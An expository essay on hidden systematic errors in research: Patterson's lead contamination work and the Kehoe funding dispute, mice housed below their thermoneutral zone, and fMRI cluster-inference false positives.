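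This was an unusually good signal because the expected amount of lead was calculated from the uranium and the known age, independently of Patterson's own lead analysis. Earlier work on ores could hardly have revealed the problem, because a microgram of stray lead makes no visible difference when the sample contains several milligrams of lead, but doubles the measured amount when it contains only one microgram.

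Patterson looked for the source and found lead in everything he used. *Creating an Environmental Legacy*, a memoir by Aines, a former member of his laboratory, mentions the air, Patterson's shoes, the dust on the windowsill and the chemical reagents. The search took years because every test of one source also picked up lead from the others. Patterson said he had to set up simultaneous equations to separate them. In another invented example, a procedure with 10 millilitres of acid yields 7 units of lead, and the same procedure with 20 millilitres yields 12. The extra acid brought 5 units, so the first 10 millilitres must also have brought 5, and everything else brought 2.

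### Clean rooms and isotope dilution

These results led Patterson to build a clean laboratory, first in Chicago and then, on a larger scale, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). According to BBVA OpenMind, he changed the pipes, sealed the room, filtered the air, washed even the smallest utensil in acid and wore a special suit. The acid wash removed lead from the utensils, and the suit kept in dust and hair. He also distilled the reagents he purchased, because most of the lead stays behind when acid evaporates and condenses in a clean vessel. Patterson said that the lead from one visitor's hair could contaminate the whole laboratory.

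These precautions made the blank smaller and therefore less variable. Measuring the tiny amount of lead that remained required a second technique, isotope dilution. Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. In ordinary lead, about 24 per cent of the atoms are lead-206 and 52 per cent are lead-208. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, can measure the ratio of these two isotopes very precisely. It is much worse at measuring how much lead the sample originally held, because some is always lost before it reaches the instrument.

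The chemist gets round this by adding a known amount of lead with an unusual mixture of isotopes, called a spike, at the beginning. Suppose the spike is 100 units of pure lead-206 and the sample contains an unknown number N of units of ordinary lead. After mixing, the ratio of lead-208 to lead-206 is

0.52N / (0.24N + 100)

If the spectrometer gives a ratio of 0.5, N must be 125. If half the mixture sticks to the glass, both isotopes lose the same share, so the ratio and the answer stay the same.

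Isotope dilution corrects for lead lost from the sample but not for stray lead that gets in. If 25 units of stray lead get into the flask, the answer rises to 150. Patterson also needed the clean room, because in an ordinary laboratory his results would have been very precise but inflated by contamination.

With both, he could carry out Brown's larger plan. Iron meteorites contain almost no uranium, so their lead still has the mixture of isotopes it had when the solar system formed. The Earth's lead has since gained atoms from decaying uranium, and comparing the two gives the planet's age. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* recounts how Patterson used a meteorite from Canyon Diablo in Arizona and in 1956 published an age of 4.55 billion years. This was still greater than the estimated age of the universe, even after Baade's correction.

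### Patterson's argument about people

Patterson then studied ocean sediments, which record how much dissolved lead passed through the sea in the distant past. The modern flow, calculated from published figures for the lead in rivers, was 100 times larger. He thought the people who produced the river figures didn't know how to measure lead, so he went to sea and collected water at different depths. The water near the surface contained far more lead than the older water below. Leaded petrol could easily account for the excess. Since 1923, oil companies had sold petrol containing tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engines from knocking, and cars released the lead into the air.

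In September 1965 Patterson published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* in a medical journal, the *Archives of Environmental Health*. Its central argument compares lead with barium, and in principle someone without a clean room could have made it. Living things need calcium and take it up readily, but they largely reject barium, which is chemically similar and poisonous. In his interview, Patterson gave the example of the gut, which he said absorbs 90 per cent of the calcium in food and about 5 per cent of the barium. Similar filtering happens at each stage from rock to plant to animal, so the ratio of barium to calcium is about 100 times lower in people than in rocks. Patterson knew this from research on fallout from atomic bomb tests.

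He expected lead, which mostly ends up in bone along with calcium, to show a similar fall. But according to the published measurements, the ratio of lead to calcium was about the same in people as in rocks, so he concluded that people contained about 100 times more lead than they should.

The argument assumed that living things exclude lead about as well as they exclude barium, which nobody had shown. It also relied on other people's measurements of lead in bones, which Patterson considered poor, but they would have had to be wrong by a factor of 100 to close the gap. He said direct measurements took about 25 years and gave a factor of 1,000.

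Patterson also estimated in *Lead Pollution* that modern food contained about 0.2 parts per million of lead, and the food of early humans perhaps 0.01. He thought that early humans swallowed about 20 micrograms of lead a day, absorbed 1 microgram of it, and carried about 2 milligrams in their bodies by old age.

Patterson also objected to calling lead levels "normal". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) explains that people used the word for values near the average, which suggested that those values were natural and therefore harmless. Patterson wanted to call them "typical" and to keep "natural" for the levels that existed before humans polluted the environment with lead.

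### Kehoe's case, and who paid for it

Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, had been the leading American authority on lead poisoning since the 1920s. General Motors hired him after workers died at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made tetraethyl lead. He measured lead in men who handled the compound and compared them with men at the same plant who did not. The second group also had lead in their blood, and he concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body.

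Critics objected that Kehoe's comparison group was contaminated. He then tested the soil, food, water and tableware in a village outside Mexico City, and took blood, urine and faeces from the villagers. He again found lead in people who did not work with it, but he also found it in the pottery they cooked in and ate from. Needleman says Kehoe dismissed this finding offhandedly. Because the two comparison groups had different sources of lead, the agreement between them looked like evidence of a natural level.

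Kehoe also argued that lead occurs naturally in rocks and soil, so nobody can avoid it completely, and Patterson agreed with this. In experiments on volunteers, Kehoe found that people usually reach a balance at which they excrete as much lead as they take in. But a balance shows only that the amount in the body has stopped changing, which can happen at a high level as well as a low one. Kehoe held that lead does no harm below a certain threshold. Patterson replied that poisoning was one end of a continuum, and that milder effects might be hard to detect or to trace to lead. He had less evidence that typical levels were harmful than that they were unnatural.

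Kehoe and Patterson drew opposite conclusions from the same level of lead in city air, a little over 1 microgram per cubic metre. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reports that Kehoe put the safe limit at about 100 micrograms, far above that level. Patterson estimated that pre-industrial air contained 0.0005 micrograms, so the modern level was about 2,000 times higher.

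Kehoe, one of the referees for the 1965 paper, recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display his faults, and called its inferences about natural lead "remarkably naive". In the same letter he accepted that humans had changed the mineral content of their own bodies, but argued that they seemed able to adapt to the lead. Patterson thought a few thousand years was far too short for humans to adapt.

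The lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold tetraethyl lead. He told a Senate committee in 1966 that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in the general population. Needleman and Nriagu both admired Patterson and criticize Kehoe harshly, but Kehoe's own testimony supports them on the funding.

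A government committee had warned in 1926 that wider use of leaded petrol might cause harm that its short study could not detect, and recommended further investigation. The Public Health Service declined to pay for it and, on Kehoe's advice, left the work to the industry. Few other people were then collecting data, which made it easier for contaminated comparison groups to go unchallenged. The industry's control of the research does not explain the high readings, because chemists with no connection to the industry were also using contaminated water and acids.

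Oil companies had funded Patterson too, because Brown had persuaded them that lead isotopes might help them find oil. By Patterson's account, they stopped after he blamed leaded petrol for the lead in the sea, and they tried to get the Atomic Energy Commission to cut off his other grants. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead in the early 1970s, it left Patterson off the committee and made Kehoe a consultant. Patterson served on the Academy's second committee, which reported in 1980, and added a dissenting chapter to its report.

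The strongest evidence against Kehoe's view came as lead disappeared from petrol. The average level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. Manufacturers had also stopped soldering food cans with lead, so petrol may not account for the whole fall, but a natural level could not have dropped by three-quarters in twenty years.

### Tuna, fresh and canned

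In *Lead in Albacore*, Settle and Patterson (1980) used the clean methods to measure lead in tuna. They reported that canned tuna contained about 10,000 times the natural concentration and that analytical error had hidden this for decades. In an ordinary laboratory, stray lead raises the reading for fresh fish by a far larger factor than the reading for canned fish, which makes the effect of canning look modest.

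They put the lead in the American diet at 0.2 parts per million, as Patterson had before, but lowered the prehistoric figure from 0.01 to less than 0.002. This raised the estimated excess in food from about 20-fold to more than 100-fold. They also compared typical American skeletons with the bones of Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier and found 500 times more lead in the Americans.

Settle and Patterson also pointed out that when biologists compared lead-treated cells with untreated ones to study lead's effects, the nutrients and reagents they gave to both contained far more lead than occurs in nature. These experiments could show what happens when cells with a lot of lead receive more, but nobody had studied cells with only the natural amount.

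### Checks on a laboratory that others could not repeat

Patterson's cleanest measurements also had a weakness, because for a long time nobody else could repeat them. He had collected old snow in the polar regions, where each year's snowfall buries the last, and found that the lead content of snow had risen 200- or 300-fold since the 1700s. Old snow contained about a thousand times less lead than the "pure" water in most laboratories. According to Patterson, other researchers took about twenty years to catch up, and many of them learned the methods from him, so they might have learned his mistakes as well.

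One check on the measurements came from Patterson's estimates of how much lead the Greeks and Romans produced, which he had based on evidence from outside chemistry, such as old mining waste and how long silver coins stay in circulation (ancient smelters got much of their silver from lead ores). French and Australian scientists later measured lead in ice from that period, and Patterson said that their curve fell right on top of his. They used techniques from his laboratory, but laboratory contamination would not rise and fall with Roman lead production.

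Seawater provided another check. Research ships and the wires that lower sampling bottles shed metal into the surrounding water. In the 1970s, marine chemists began to protect their samples from both, and the accepted concentrations of copper, zinc and several other metals fell, often by a factor of ten or more. In *Lead concentrations in the northeast Pacific*, Schaule and Patterson (1981) used isotope dilution on 34 samples and a deep-water sampler that kept out contamination from the ship and its wire. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) tabulates some of their results in *Lead depth profiles*, along with Atlantic results they published in 1983. The concentrations are in picomoles per kilogram, and 5 pmol/kg is about one part of lead per trillion parts of water.

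| Depth | Pacific | Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 65.7 | 160 |
| 400 metres | 67.6 | 170 |
| 1,000 metres | 21.7 | 77 |
| About 3,000 metres | 8.2 | 26 |
| 4,000 metres | 5.3 | no sample |

Water at neighbouring depths has usually had a similar history, and mixing blurs sharp differences, so the true lead concentration should change gradually with depth. Contamination tends to vary haphazardly from bottle to bottle, for example when a flake of rust falls into one of them, and this makes the profile jagged. Chemists could therefore treat a smooth profile as a sign that contamination was small compared with the water's own lead. For some metals, such as cadmium and zinc, they could also compare the profile with those of nutrients, which they measure by other methods. Plankton take up these metals near the surface and release them at depth, as they do nutrients, so the profiles should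 be similar.

Contamination that added the same amount of lead to every bottle would still give a smooth profile, because it would shift the whole curve equally. But this error cannot be larger than the lowest reading, so if the deep Pacific gives 5 picomoles in total, the error is at most 5, which is small compared with the 66 at the surface. Lead from the ship might still have raised the surface reading alone, but that is hard to reconcile with the samples from 400 metres, far below any hull, which contained just as much lead.

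## Laboratory mice housed below their comfortable temperature

Researchers study human disease in mice more than in any other animal. They keep most of those mice at about 20 to 24°C, which is comfortable for a person in a lab coat but cold for a mouse. The people who run mouse laboratories chose this temperature and wrote it into their guidelines, whereas chemists did not know that lead was getting into their samples.

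### How a mouse keeps warm

An animal's thermoneutral zone is the range of surrounding temperatures in which it can maintain its normal body temperature using only the heat from its ordinary metabolism and changes in blood flow. In colder surroundings, it has to burn extra fuel. *Genomic, microbial and environmental standardization in animal experimentation limiting immunological discovery* puts the zone for mice at 30 to 32°C. Rhaman, Kardol and colleagues (2026), in *Under Control?*, give a wider range of 26 to 34°C for mice, and about 18 to 22°C for a clothed person.

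Small animals cool quickly because they have a lot of surface for their volume. The heat an animal loses is roughly proportional to the difference between its body temperature, about 37°C for a mouse, and the temperature T of the air:

heat loss ≈ C × (37 − T)

where C depends on the animal's size, fur and nest. The difference is 7 degrees at 30°C and 15 degrees at 22°C, so a mouse at 22°C has to produce about twice as much heat. Fischer, Cannon and Nedergaard (2017), in *Optimal housing temperatures for mice to mimic the thermal environment of humans*, measured mice at 21°C and then moved them to 30°C, and the animals' metabolic rate fell by about half.

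A mouse housed at 22°C keeps its body at 37°C, so taking its temperature does not reveal the strain. But it eats about 40 per cent more than it would at 30°C, and its heart beats about 600 times a minute instead of 350 to 400. Its nerves also release more noradrenaline, a stress chemical that makes brown fat burn fuel to produce heat. Most other cells, including immune cells, also have receptors for noradrenaline.

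The US National Research Council recommends 20 to 26°C for laboratory mice, and many facilities stay at the lower end. Hylander, Repasky and Sexton (2022), in *Using Mice to Model Human Disease*, describe this range as a compromise for staff comfort. They say researchers who think about housing at all mostly assume that the guidelines are best for the mice.

### Results that replicate at one temperature

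Suppose that the effect of a drug depends on the temperature of the room:

effect = effect at 22°C + k × (T − 22)

If every laboratory works at 22°C, the last term is zero whatever the value of k. Ten laboratories, or ten tests of an AI model that all shared one condition, could agree perfectly without providing any information about k. Their result would be correct for mice at 22°C, and the mistake would be applying it to warm mice or to people. Real mouse rooms differ in temperature by a degree or two, but they also differ in food, bedding and handling, so the effect of temperature is hard to isolate.

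An early example comes from obesity research. Brown fat produces heat using a protein called UCP1, so mice without it should burn less fuel and get fat. They did not become obese at standard temperatures, but they did when Feldmann and colleagues housed them at thermoneutrality in 2009. A plausible explanation is that in a cool room the mice had to keep warm in less efficient ways, such as shivering, and burned the fuel they would otherwise have stored.

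Cool housing can also make a useless drug look promising. Fischer, Cannon and Nedergaard (2019), in *The answer to the question "What is the best housing temperature…"*, discuss substances that seem to slim mice by activating brown fat. Several of them actually damage the fur or widen the blood vessels in the skin, so the mouse loses more heat, burns more fuel to replace it and gets thinner. At thermoneutrality the brown fat no longer responds, and a person who wears clothes would presumably gain nothing from the drug. Conversely, a mouse in a cool room eats a lot to stay warm, which can hide the effect of a drug that reduces appetite.

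Immunologists had also thought that certain mice were resistant to graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the recipient's body. *Thermoneutrality and Immunity* (Vialard and Olivier, 2020) describes experiments in which these mice became severely ill when housed at thermoneutrality. The mice also lost their resistance in a cool room if researchers blocked their noradrenaline receptors, so the resistance came at least partly from the cold.

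### Tumours in cool and warm mice

According to Medical Xpress (2016), the immunologist Elizabeth Repasky, Bonnie Hylander and their colleagues at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute studied how cold stress affects how well a mouse's immune system fights tumours. *Baseline tumor growth and immune control in laboratory mice* (Kokolus et al., 2013) reports their results. The researchers kept some mice at standard temperature and others at 30 to 31°C, and gave them tumours of the skin, colon, pancreas or breast. In the warm mice, fewer tumours formed, and those that did grew more slowly and spread less.

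The warm mice had more CD8+ T cells, which can kill cancer cells, in and around their tumours, and more of these cells were active. They also had fewer of two kinds of cells that restrain the immune response. When mice could choose where to stay, those with tumours picked warmer places than healthy ones did.

There is good evidence that the slower tumour growth in warmer mice depends on T cells. In *The impact of metabolic stress on anti-tumor immunity in laboratory mice*, Kokolus, Capitano and colleagues (2013) studied mice with defective immune systems and mice from which they had removed the CD8+ T cells. In both groups, tumours grew equally fast at the two temperatures. If warmth acted on the tumour directly, or if cool mice grew bigger tumours because they ate more and gained more weight, these mice should have shown a difference too.

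The experiments were small. A follow-up by Kokolus, Spangler and colleagues (2014), *Stressful Presentations*, compared 22°C with 30°C using five mice per group and again found smaller breast tumours in the warm mice. *Effect of Different Ambient Temperatures on Reproductive Outcome and Stress Level* objects that some of the effects attributed to room temperature appeared only after researchers had heated mice to a feverish body temperature of 39 or 40°C for six hours. That is a fair criticism of those experiments, but not of the Roswell Park housing studies, in which the warm and cool mice had the same core temperature.

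### Blocking the stress signal

If cold weakens the immune response through noradrenaline, a drug that blocks noradrenaline receptors should help a mouse even in a cool room. Beta-blockers, used for high blood pressure and heart disease, block these receptors. Repasky's group tested them together with anti-PD-1 immunotherapy, which blocks PD-1, a receptor that acts as a brake on T cells, so that the cells can attack a tumour.

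Bucsek, Qiao and colleagues reported in *β-Adrenergic Signaling in Mice Housed at Standard Temperatures* (2017) that an anti-PD-1 drug worked better against both a breast tumour and a melanoma when mice were housed at 30°C rather than 22°C. They also reduced the stress signal from noradrenaline without warming the room, by giving beta-blockers to cool mice and by using mice that lacked one of the receptors. Warming the room also changes a mouse's appetite, sleep and activity, so on its own it would be weak evidence about noradrenaline, whereas the drug and the missing gene act directly on the receptor. *The neuro–metabolic–immune axis in breast cancer*, a review from October 2026, adds that the beta-blocker propranolol no longer held back the breast tumour once researchers had removed the CD8+ T cells.

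Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Adrenergic Signaling*, connect these results with records in which cancer patients who happened to be taking beta-blockers did better than others. But patients who take beta-blockers differ from other patients in many ways. And a beta-blocker may help a cold mouse by removing a stress that a patient in a warm room does not have. Patients may have other sources of stress, such as fear or pain, but the mouse experiments cannot show how much these matter.

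Nordic Life Science's *Cool room temperature inhibited cancer growth in mice* reports that Yihai Cao's group at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden found that tumours grew more slowly in mice at 4°C than at 30°C. In the cold, active brown fat takes up sugar that the tumour needs. If both groups are right, and their results don't differ because of the kinds of tumour they used, tumour growth must peak between 4°C and 30°C. The standard temperature could be near that peak.

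The direction of the effect also depends on the disease. According to Vialard and Olivier, warm housing worsens obesity and hardening of the arteries in mice but eases asthma and influenza. Researchers therefore can't correct decades of mouse experiments with a single factor, the way astronomers could correct their old Cepheid distances by doubling them all.

### Which temperature is most like a human's?

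John Speakman and Jaap Keijer argued in a 2013 paper that mice should not be housed at 30°C if the aim is to learn about people. Over a day, people use about 1.7 times their basal metabolic rate, which is the energy they would use lying still, fasting and comfortably warm. To match that ratio in mice, Speakman and Keijer took a mouse's energy use at 30°C as its basal rate and found that it used 1.7 times as much at about 23°C. They also argued that people usually live a few degrees below thermoneutrality. They thought even 20°C could be acceptable for mice with nests and company, in which case laboratories would not have to change anything.

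Fischer, Cannon and Nedergaard thought that the basal rate was wrong. Laboratories often measure many cages in turn, sampling each for one minute every 15 to 60 minutes. Each figure therefore mixes periods of rest with bursts of activity. Fischer and his colleagues measured seven mice at 30°C every other minute and took the lowest ten minutes in a row as the resting rate. This was about 0.20 watts, while the average over the day was 0.36 watts, so the ratio was

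0.36 / 0.20 = 1.8

The mice already matched people at 30°C. In a second group of seven at 21°C, the ratio was 3.1. These mice lived alone, and the researchers removed their nests for the measurements, so mice in a shared cage with bedding would probably be closer to the human figure.

Keijer, Li and Speakman answered with their own measurements in *What is the best housing temperature to translate mouse experiments to humans?* (2019). Using 12-minute readings, they got a ratio of 1.66 at 30°C, close to Fischer's. They raised their recommendation to between 25.5 and 27.6°C, or as high as 29.1°C for one version of the human ratio. Fischer and his colleagues declared that everyone now agreed on thermoneutrality, but their opponents disagreed in a note titled *To best mimic human thermal conditions, mice should be housed slightly below thermoneutrality* (2019).

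The two groups now differ by only a few degrees, and both recommend a warmer room than most mice live in. Keijer's group still considers 20°C useful for some experiments, because certain responses disappear at 30°C. Fischer's group considers such responses misleading for human medicine, and it has the better argument on the slimming drugs. But a mouse that matches humans on one energy ratio still differs from them in other ways. A cold mouse gets much of its extra heat from brown fat, whereas a person's extra energy use comes mostly from working muscles. One temperature may not suit all mice, since pregnant and nursing females produce extra heat and probably do better in a cooler room.

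### The experimenter and the germs

Temperature is one of several conditions that mouse researchers overlooked. In 2014 Robert Sorge, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues reported that mice and rats injected with an irritant showed less pain in their facial expressions when a man was in the room than when a woman or nobody was. A T-shirt worn by a man and bedding from unfamiliar males of other species had the same effect, which pointed to smell. The scent raised the animals' stress hormones, and stress dulls pain.

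Unlike temperature, the experimenter's sex varies between laboratories, so it can make their results disagree. But papers rarely recorded who had handled the animals, so readers could not have traced a disagreement to the experimenter's sex. If a man tests the treated mice and a woman tests the untreated ones, the mice's response to the man's scent can also be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

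Germs are more like temperature, because laboratories everywhere try to keep them out. Infections used to ruin experiments, so breeders now raise mice behind barriers, with filtered air and sterile food. Lalit Beura, David Masopust and colleagues reported in 2016 that adult laboratory mice have immune systems resembling those of newborn babies. The mice lack many of the memory T cells that adult humans build up through infections, and that wild and pet-shop mice also have. When the researchers housed laboratory mice with pet-shop mice, some of the laboratory mice died of infections. The survivors developed the missing cells, and gene activity in their blood cells became more like that of adult humans.

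The microbes that mice carry can matter a great deal for drug safety testing. In 2006 an antibody called TGN1412 put six healthy volunteers at a London hospital into intensive care. In 2019 Stephan Rosshart, Barbara Rehermann and colleagues implanted embryos of a laboratory strain in wild mice, so that the offspring had laboratory genes and wild microbes. An antibody of the same type as TGN1412 caused inflammation in these mice, as TGN1412 had in the volunteers, but in ordinary laboratory mice it mainly increased the cells that calm the immune system.

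### Varying conditions on purpose

Researchers use similar mice and keep them in similar conditions so that results vary less and fewer animals are needed to detect an effect. In 2000 the animal behaviour researcher Hanno Würbel argued that standardisation can also make results harder to reproduce elsewhere, because the more narrowly a laboratory fixes its conditions, the more its results may depend on them. He called this problem the standardisation fallacy.

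A year earlier, John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek had run the same behavioural tests on the same strains of mice in three laboratories. They matched the equipment, the animals' ages and the daily schedule as closely as they could, but some results still differed between the sites.

Würbel and his colleagues proposed deliberately varying conditions within an experiment. A researcher might use mice of several ages, giving half of each age group the drug and the other half a placebo. An effect that appears at every age is more likely to hold in another laboratory. Early work in which the group varied the animals' age and housing was encouraging. But in a 2011 trial in six laboratories, varying age and cage furnishings made the results only slightly more consistent, because the unplanned differences between the laboratories were much larger.

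Using several laboratories also brings in those unplanned differences. In 2018, Bernhard Voelkl, Würbel and colleagues simulated this with data from 440 animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. They measured the share of studies whose margin of error included the treatment's average effect across all the studies. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories raised this share by up to 42 percentage points. Adding animals in a single laboratory lowered it, because the margin of error shrank around a result specific to that laboratory. They treated the average as the true effect, but it came from the same studies, so it would include any error they all shared.

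Adding laboratories would not have revealed the effect of temperature either, because nobody varies a shared condition until somebody suspects it matters. The test can then be cheap. *Acute radiotherapy-associated oral pain may promote tumor growth at distant sites* reports a tumour experiment run at two temperatures, with a seedling heat mat under some of the cages to warm the bedding to about 31°C. Hylander and her colleagues built a cage with space for a hand-warmer under the floor, and mice with tumours did about as well in it as in a warm room.

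Few laboratories seem to have changed their practice. Rhaman and colleagues reviewed 170 studies, published between 2020 and January 2025, of how mice respond to heat. In 142 of them (83 per cent), the comparison group lived below 26°C. The review is inconsistent about how many studies kept the comparison group at a comfortable temperature, giving seven in one place and two in another. Two-thirds of the studies came from China and none was solely about cancer or drug testing, so the figures may not apply to mouse research as a whole. Still, one would expect researchers who study heat to be more careful about temperature than most.

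Laboratories keep mice below their comfortable temperature partly because several experiments often share a room with a single thermostat, and staff find it hard to work at 30°C. Rhaman and colleagues recommend about 26°C with plenty of nesting material, which US guidelines already allow.

Cold comparison groups can produce wrong results in this field too. Rhaman and colleagues discuss a study that kept its comparison mice at 24°C and found that exposure to 35°C slowed the heart. They attribute the drop to the warmed mice no longer being cold, since the cold had been keeping their heart rate high. Another 16 studies described temperatures within the mice's comfortable range as heat exposure.

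## Noise and head movement in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) shows which parts of a living brain become active during a task. For well over a decade, most fMRI users overlooked two variables. One was how random noise spreads across the brain, which the standard software described with the wrong formula. The other was head movement far too small to see. Researchers cannot switch off the noise in a living brain to test its effect, the way mouse researchers can warm some cages to test the effect of temperature. The error in the software became clear only when researchers analysed thousands of groups of scans in which there was no real effect to find.

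### From scans to a map

An fMRI scanner detects the firing of brain cells only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue receives extra blood, and oxygen-rich blood gives a slightly different magnetic signal. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 3 millimetres wide, and records a signal from each every two or three seconds. In a simple experiment, a volunteer might tap a finger for 30 seconds, rest for 30 seconds, and repeat this several times.

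The software lines up the images to correct for head movement, fits each brain to a common template, and blurs the images slightly by averaging neighbouring voxels. It then predicts how the signal would rise and fall in a voxel that responded to the tapping, and measures how closely each voxel's actual signal matches that prediction. It combines the volunteers' results and gives each voxel a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if the voxel did not respond to the tapping.

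Testing every voxel in a whole brain takes roughly 50,000 separate tests, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. If a researcher accepts every voxel with a p-value below 0.001, about 50 voxels will look active by chance. Researchers therefore try to hold the false-positive rate for the whole brain at 5 per cent, so that if there is no effect anywhere, they report one or more active regions in only 5 per cent of experiments. The simplest way is to accept only voxels with a p-value below one in a million (0.05 divided by 50,000), but that misses many real effects.

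Most researchers test clusters instead. A cluster is a group of touching voxels that all pass a first p-value threshold, commonly 0.01 or 0.001. Real activity tends to cover many neighbouring voxels, while chance should mostly produce small clusters. The software calculates the cluster size that chance alone would exceed in only 5 per cent of experiments, and researchers report the clusters larger than that.

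### A salmon and a null test

A null test runs a tool on material where it should find nothing, to see how often it finds something. Researchers can run null tests on tools that read an AI model's internal activity. The best-known example from brain imaging is from 2009, when Craig Bennett and colleagues presented scans of a dead Atlantic salmon at a conference. They had shown the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling.

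Bennett and his colleagues analysed the scans as if the fish were a human volunteer. With a threshold of 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared active, some of them side by side in the salmon's brain. Chance alone would produce about eight on average. When they corrected for the number of tests, the activity disappeared.

Statisticians already knew what happens without a correction, but many brain researchers still published without one. The salmon was much weaker evidence about whether the corrections worked, because one fish can't show whether a method goes wrong in 5 per cent of experiments or 50. A dead fish also has no pulse or breathing, so its scans lack much of the noise in a living person's.

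### What the software assumed about noise

The noise in one voxel resembles the noise in the voxels around it. Chance produces larger clusters when this resemblance extends farther. Software that underestimates how far it extends will set the minimum cluster size too low and accept clusters of pure noise.

Three packages dominate the field. SPM and FSL calculate the size limit from a mathematical approximation called random field theory, while AFNI simulates brains full of noise and counts the clusters. All three assumed that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls with the distance r between them along a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

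f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

where b sets the width. The team that maintains AFNI, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, found that the real correlation also falls quickly at first but then levels off into a long tail. A mixture of two curves fits it better:

h(r) = a exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) exp(−r / c)

The difference is large between distant voxels. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, a study that used the newer formula, gives values of about 0.72 for a, 3.4 millimetres for b and 12.1 millimetres for c. With these values, the correlation is 0.13 between voxels 10 millimetres apart and 0.05 between voxels 20 millimetres apart. A Gaussian curve that drops to one half at the same distance as the mixture would give 0.03 at 10 millimetres and less than one millionth at 20 millimetres.

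The packages also assumed that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) found that smoothness varies across the brain and that false clusters appeared most often where the noise was smoothest.

### Three million analyses with nothing to find

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson published the full version of their null test as *Cluster failure* (2016). They used scans of 499 healthy people resting in scanners in Beijing, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Oulu (Finland). They invented the timings of a task that nobody had performed and used the software to look for responses to it. In some analyses they looked for activity in a single group, and in others for a difference between two randomly drawn groups. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings,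 about 3 million in all, and counted how many produced a false finding.

Tests of single voxels kept the false-positive rate at or below 5 per cent, but tests of clusters did not. In Cox and colleagues' summary of the results, most methods had rates of 15 to 40 per cent when the first threshold was 0.01, and 5 to 15 per cent when it was 0.001. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017) explained in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* that the highest rate, 70 per cent, came from one combination of settings in FSL, with a single group of 40 people from Oulu. They had quoted that rate to show how severe the problem could be, and agreed that it gave too pessimistic a view.

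They also tried a permutation test, which needs no formula for the noise. To compare two groups, the computer reshuffles the people between the groups thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster from the original grouping counts as a finding only if it is larger than 95 per cent of these. The permutation test had the intended false-positive rate of 5 per cent in all the two-group comparisons, which is good evidence that the formulas were at fault.

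With single groups, the permutation test sometimes failed too, and Cox and colleagues pointed out that its worst false-positive rate was 40 per cent. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced the single-group failures largely to artefacts such as the signal from a large vein along the top of the brain, which happened to follow the invented task in many of the Oulu volunteers. Some of the 70 per cent therefore probably came from the vein. Comparing two groups cancels out the vein's signal, so the two-group comparisons are the fairer test of the noise formula.

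AFNI's false-positive rates were high in some comparisons, and while looking for the reason the researchers discovered a 15-year-old bug. AFNI's program smoothed its simulated noise as if there were zeros beyond the edge of the image, which made the size limits slightly too small. The AFNI team fixed the bug in May 2015 and logged the change as minor. The bug mattered much less than the noise formula, though several news outlets made it the main story. In an example from Eklund and his colleagues, fixing the bug lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0 to 27.1 per cent at a first threshold of 0.01, and from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent at 0.001.

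### Which settings were at fault

Flandin and Friston, two of SPM's developers, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that cluster tests fail only when the first threshold is too low. They said this was well known, since random field theory relies on approximations that hold only at high thresholds. They reran one of the two-group comparisons at a threshold of 0.001, with voxels close to their original size, and got acceptable error rates.

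The advice to use a threshold of 0.001 is sound, but many users had not followed it. FSL's default was 0.01, and about 65 per cent of the FSL studies in one review used it. SPM's default was 0.001, and about 70 per cent of SPM studies used it. A laboratory's risk of false findings therefore depended partly on which software package it used.

The low threshold also doesn't fully explain the false positives. AFNI's simulations don't rely on those approximations, so they should work at any threshold if the simulated noise is realistic. When Cox and colleagues replaced the Gaussian curve with the long-tailed one, the false-positive rates at 0.01 fell by much more than they had after the bug fix, although many were still above 5 per cent. The two explanations are compatible, because a low threshold produces wide clusters, and the Gaussian curve is least accurate over long distances.

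Other critics questioned the null test. A resting brain is still active, and because everyone had the same invented timings, the software might have detected something real that the volunteers shared, such as a change at the start of the scan. Eklund and his colleagues tested this objection in 2018 by giving each person different random timings, and the false-positive rates did not fall. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) noted that results from random field theory depend heavily on the voxel size researchers choose when they fit brains to the template.

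### Forty thousand studies, or three thousand

*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies. That was roughly the number of fMRI papers in existence. Nichols regretted the figure and worked out a better one on his blog, in posts that include NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). About 80 per cent of the papers contained original data, 59 per cent of those corrected for multiple tests, and 79 per cent of those used clusters:

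40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 ≈ 15,000

About 24 per cent of these, or around 3,500 papers, used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. The journal at first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but soon agreed to. In 2018 the researchers estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI studies had used the worst setting.

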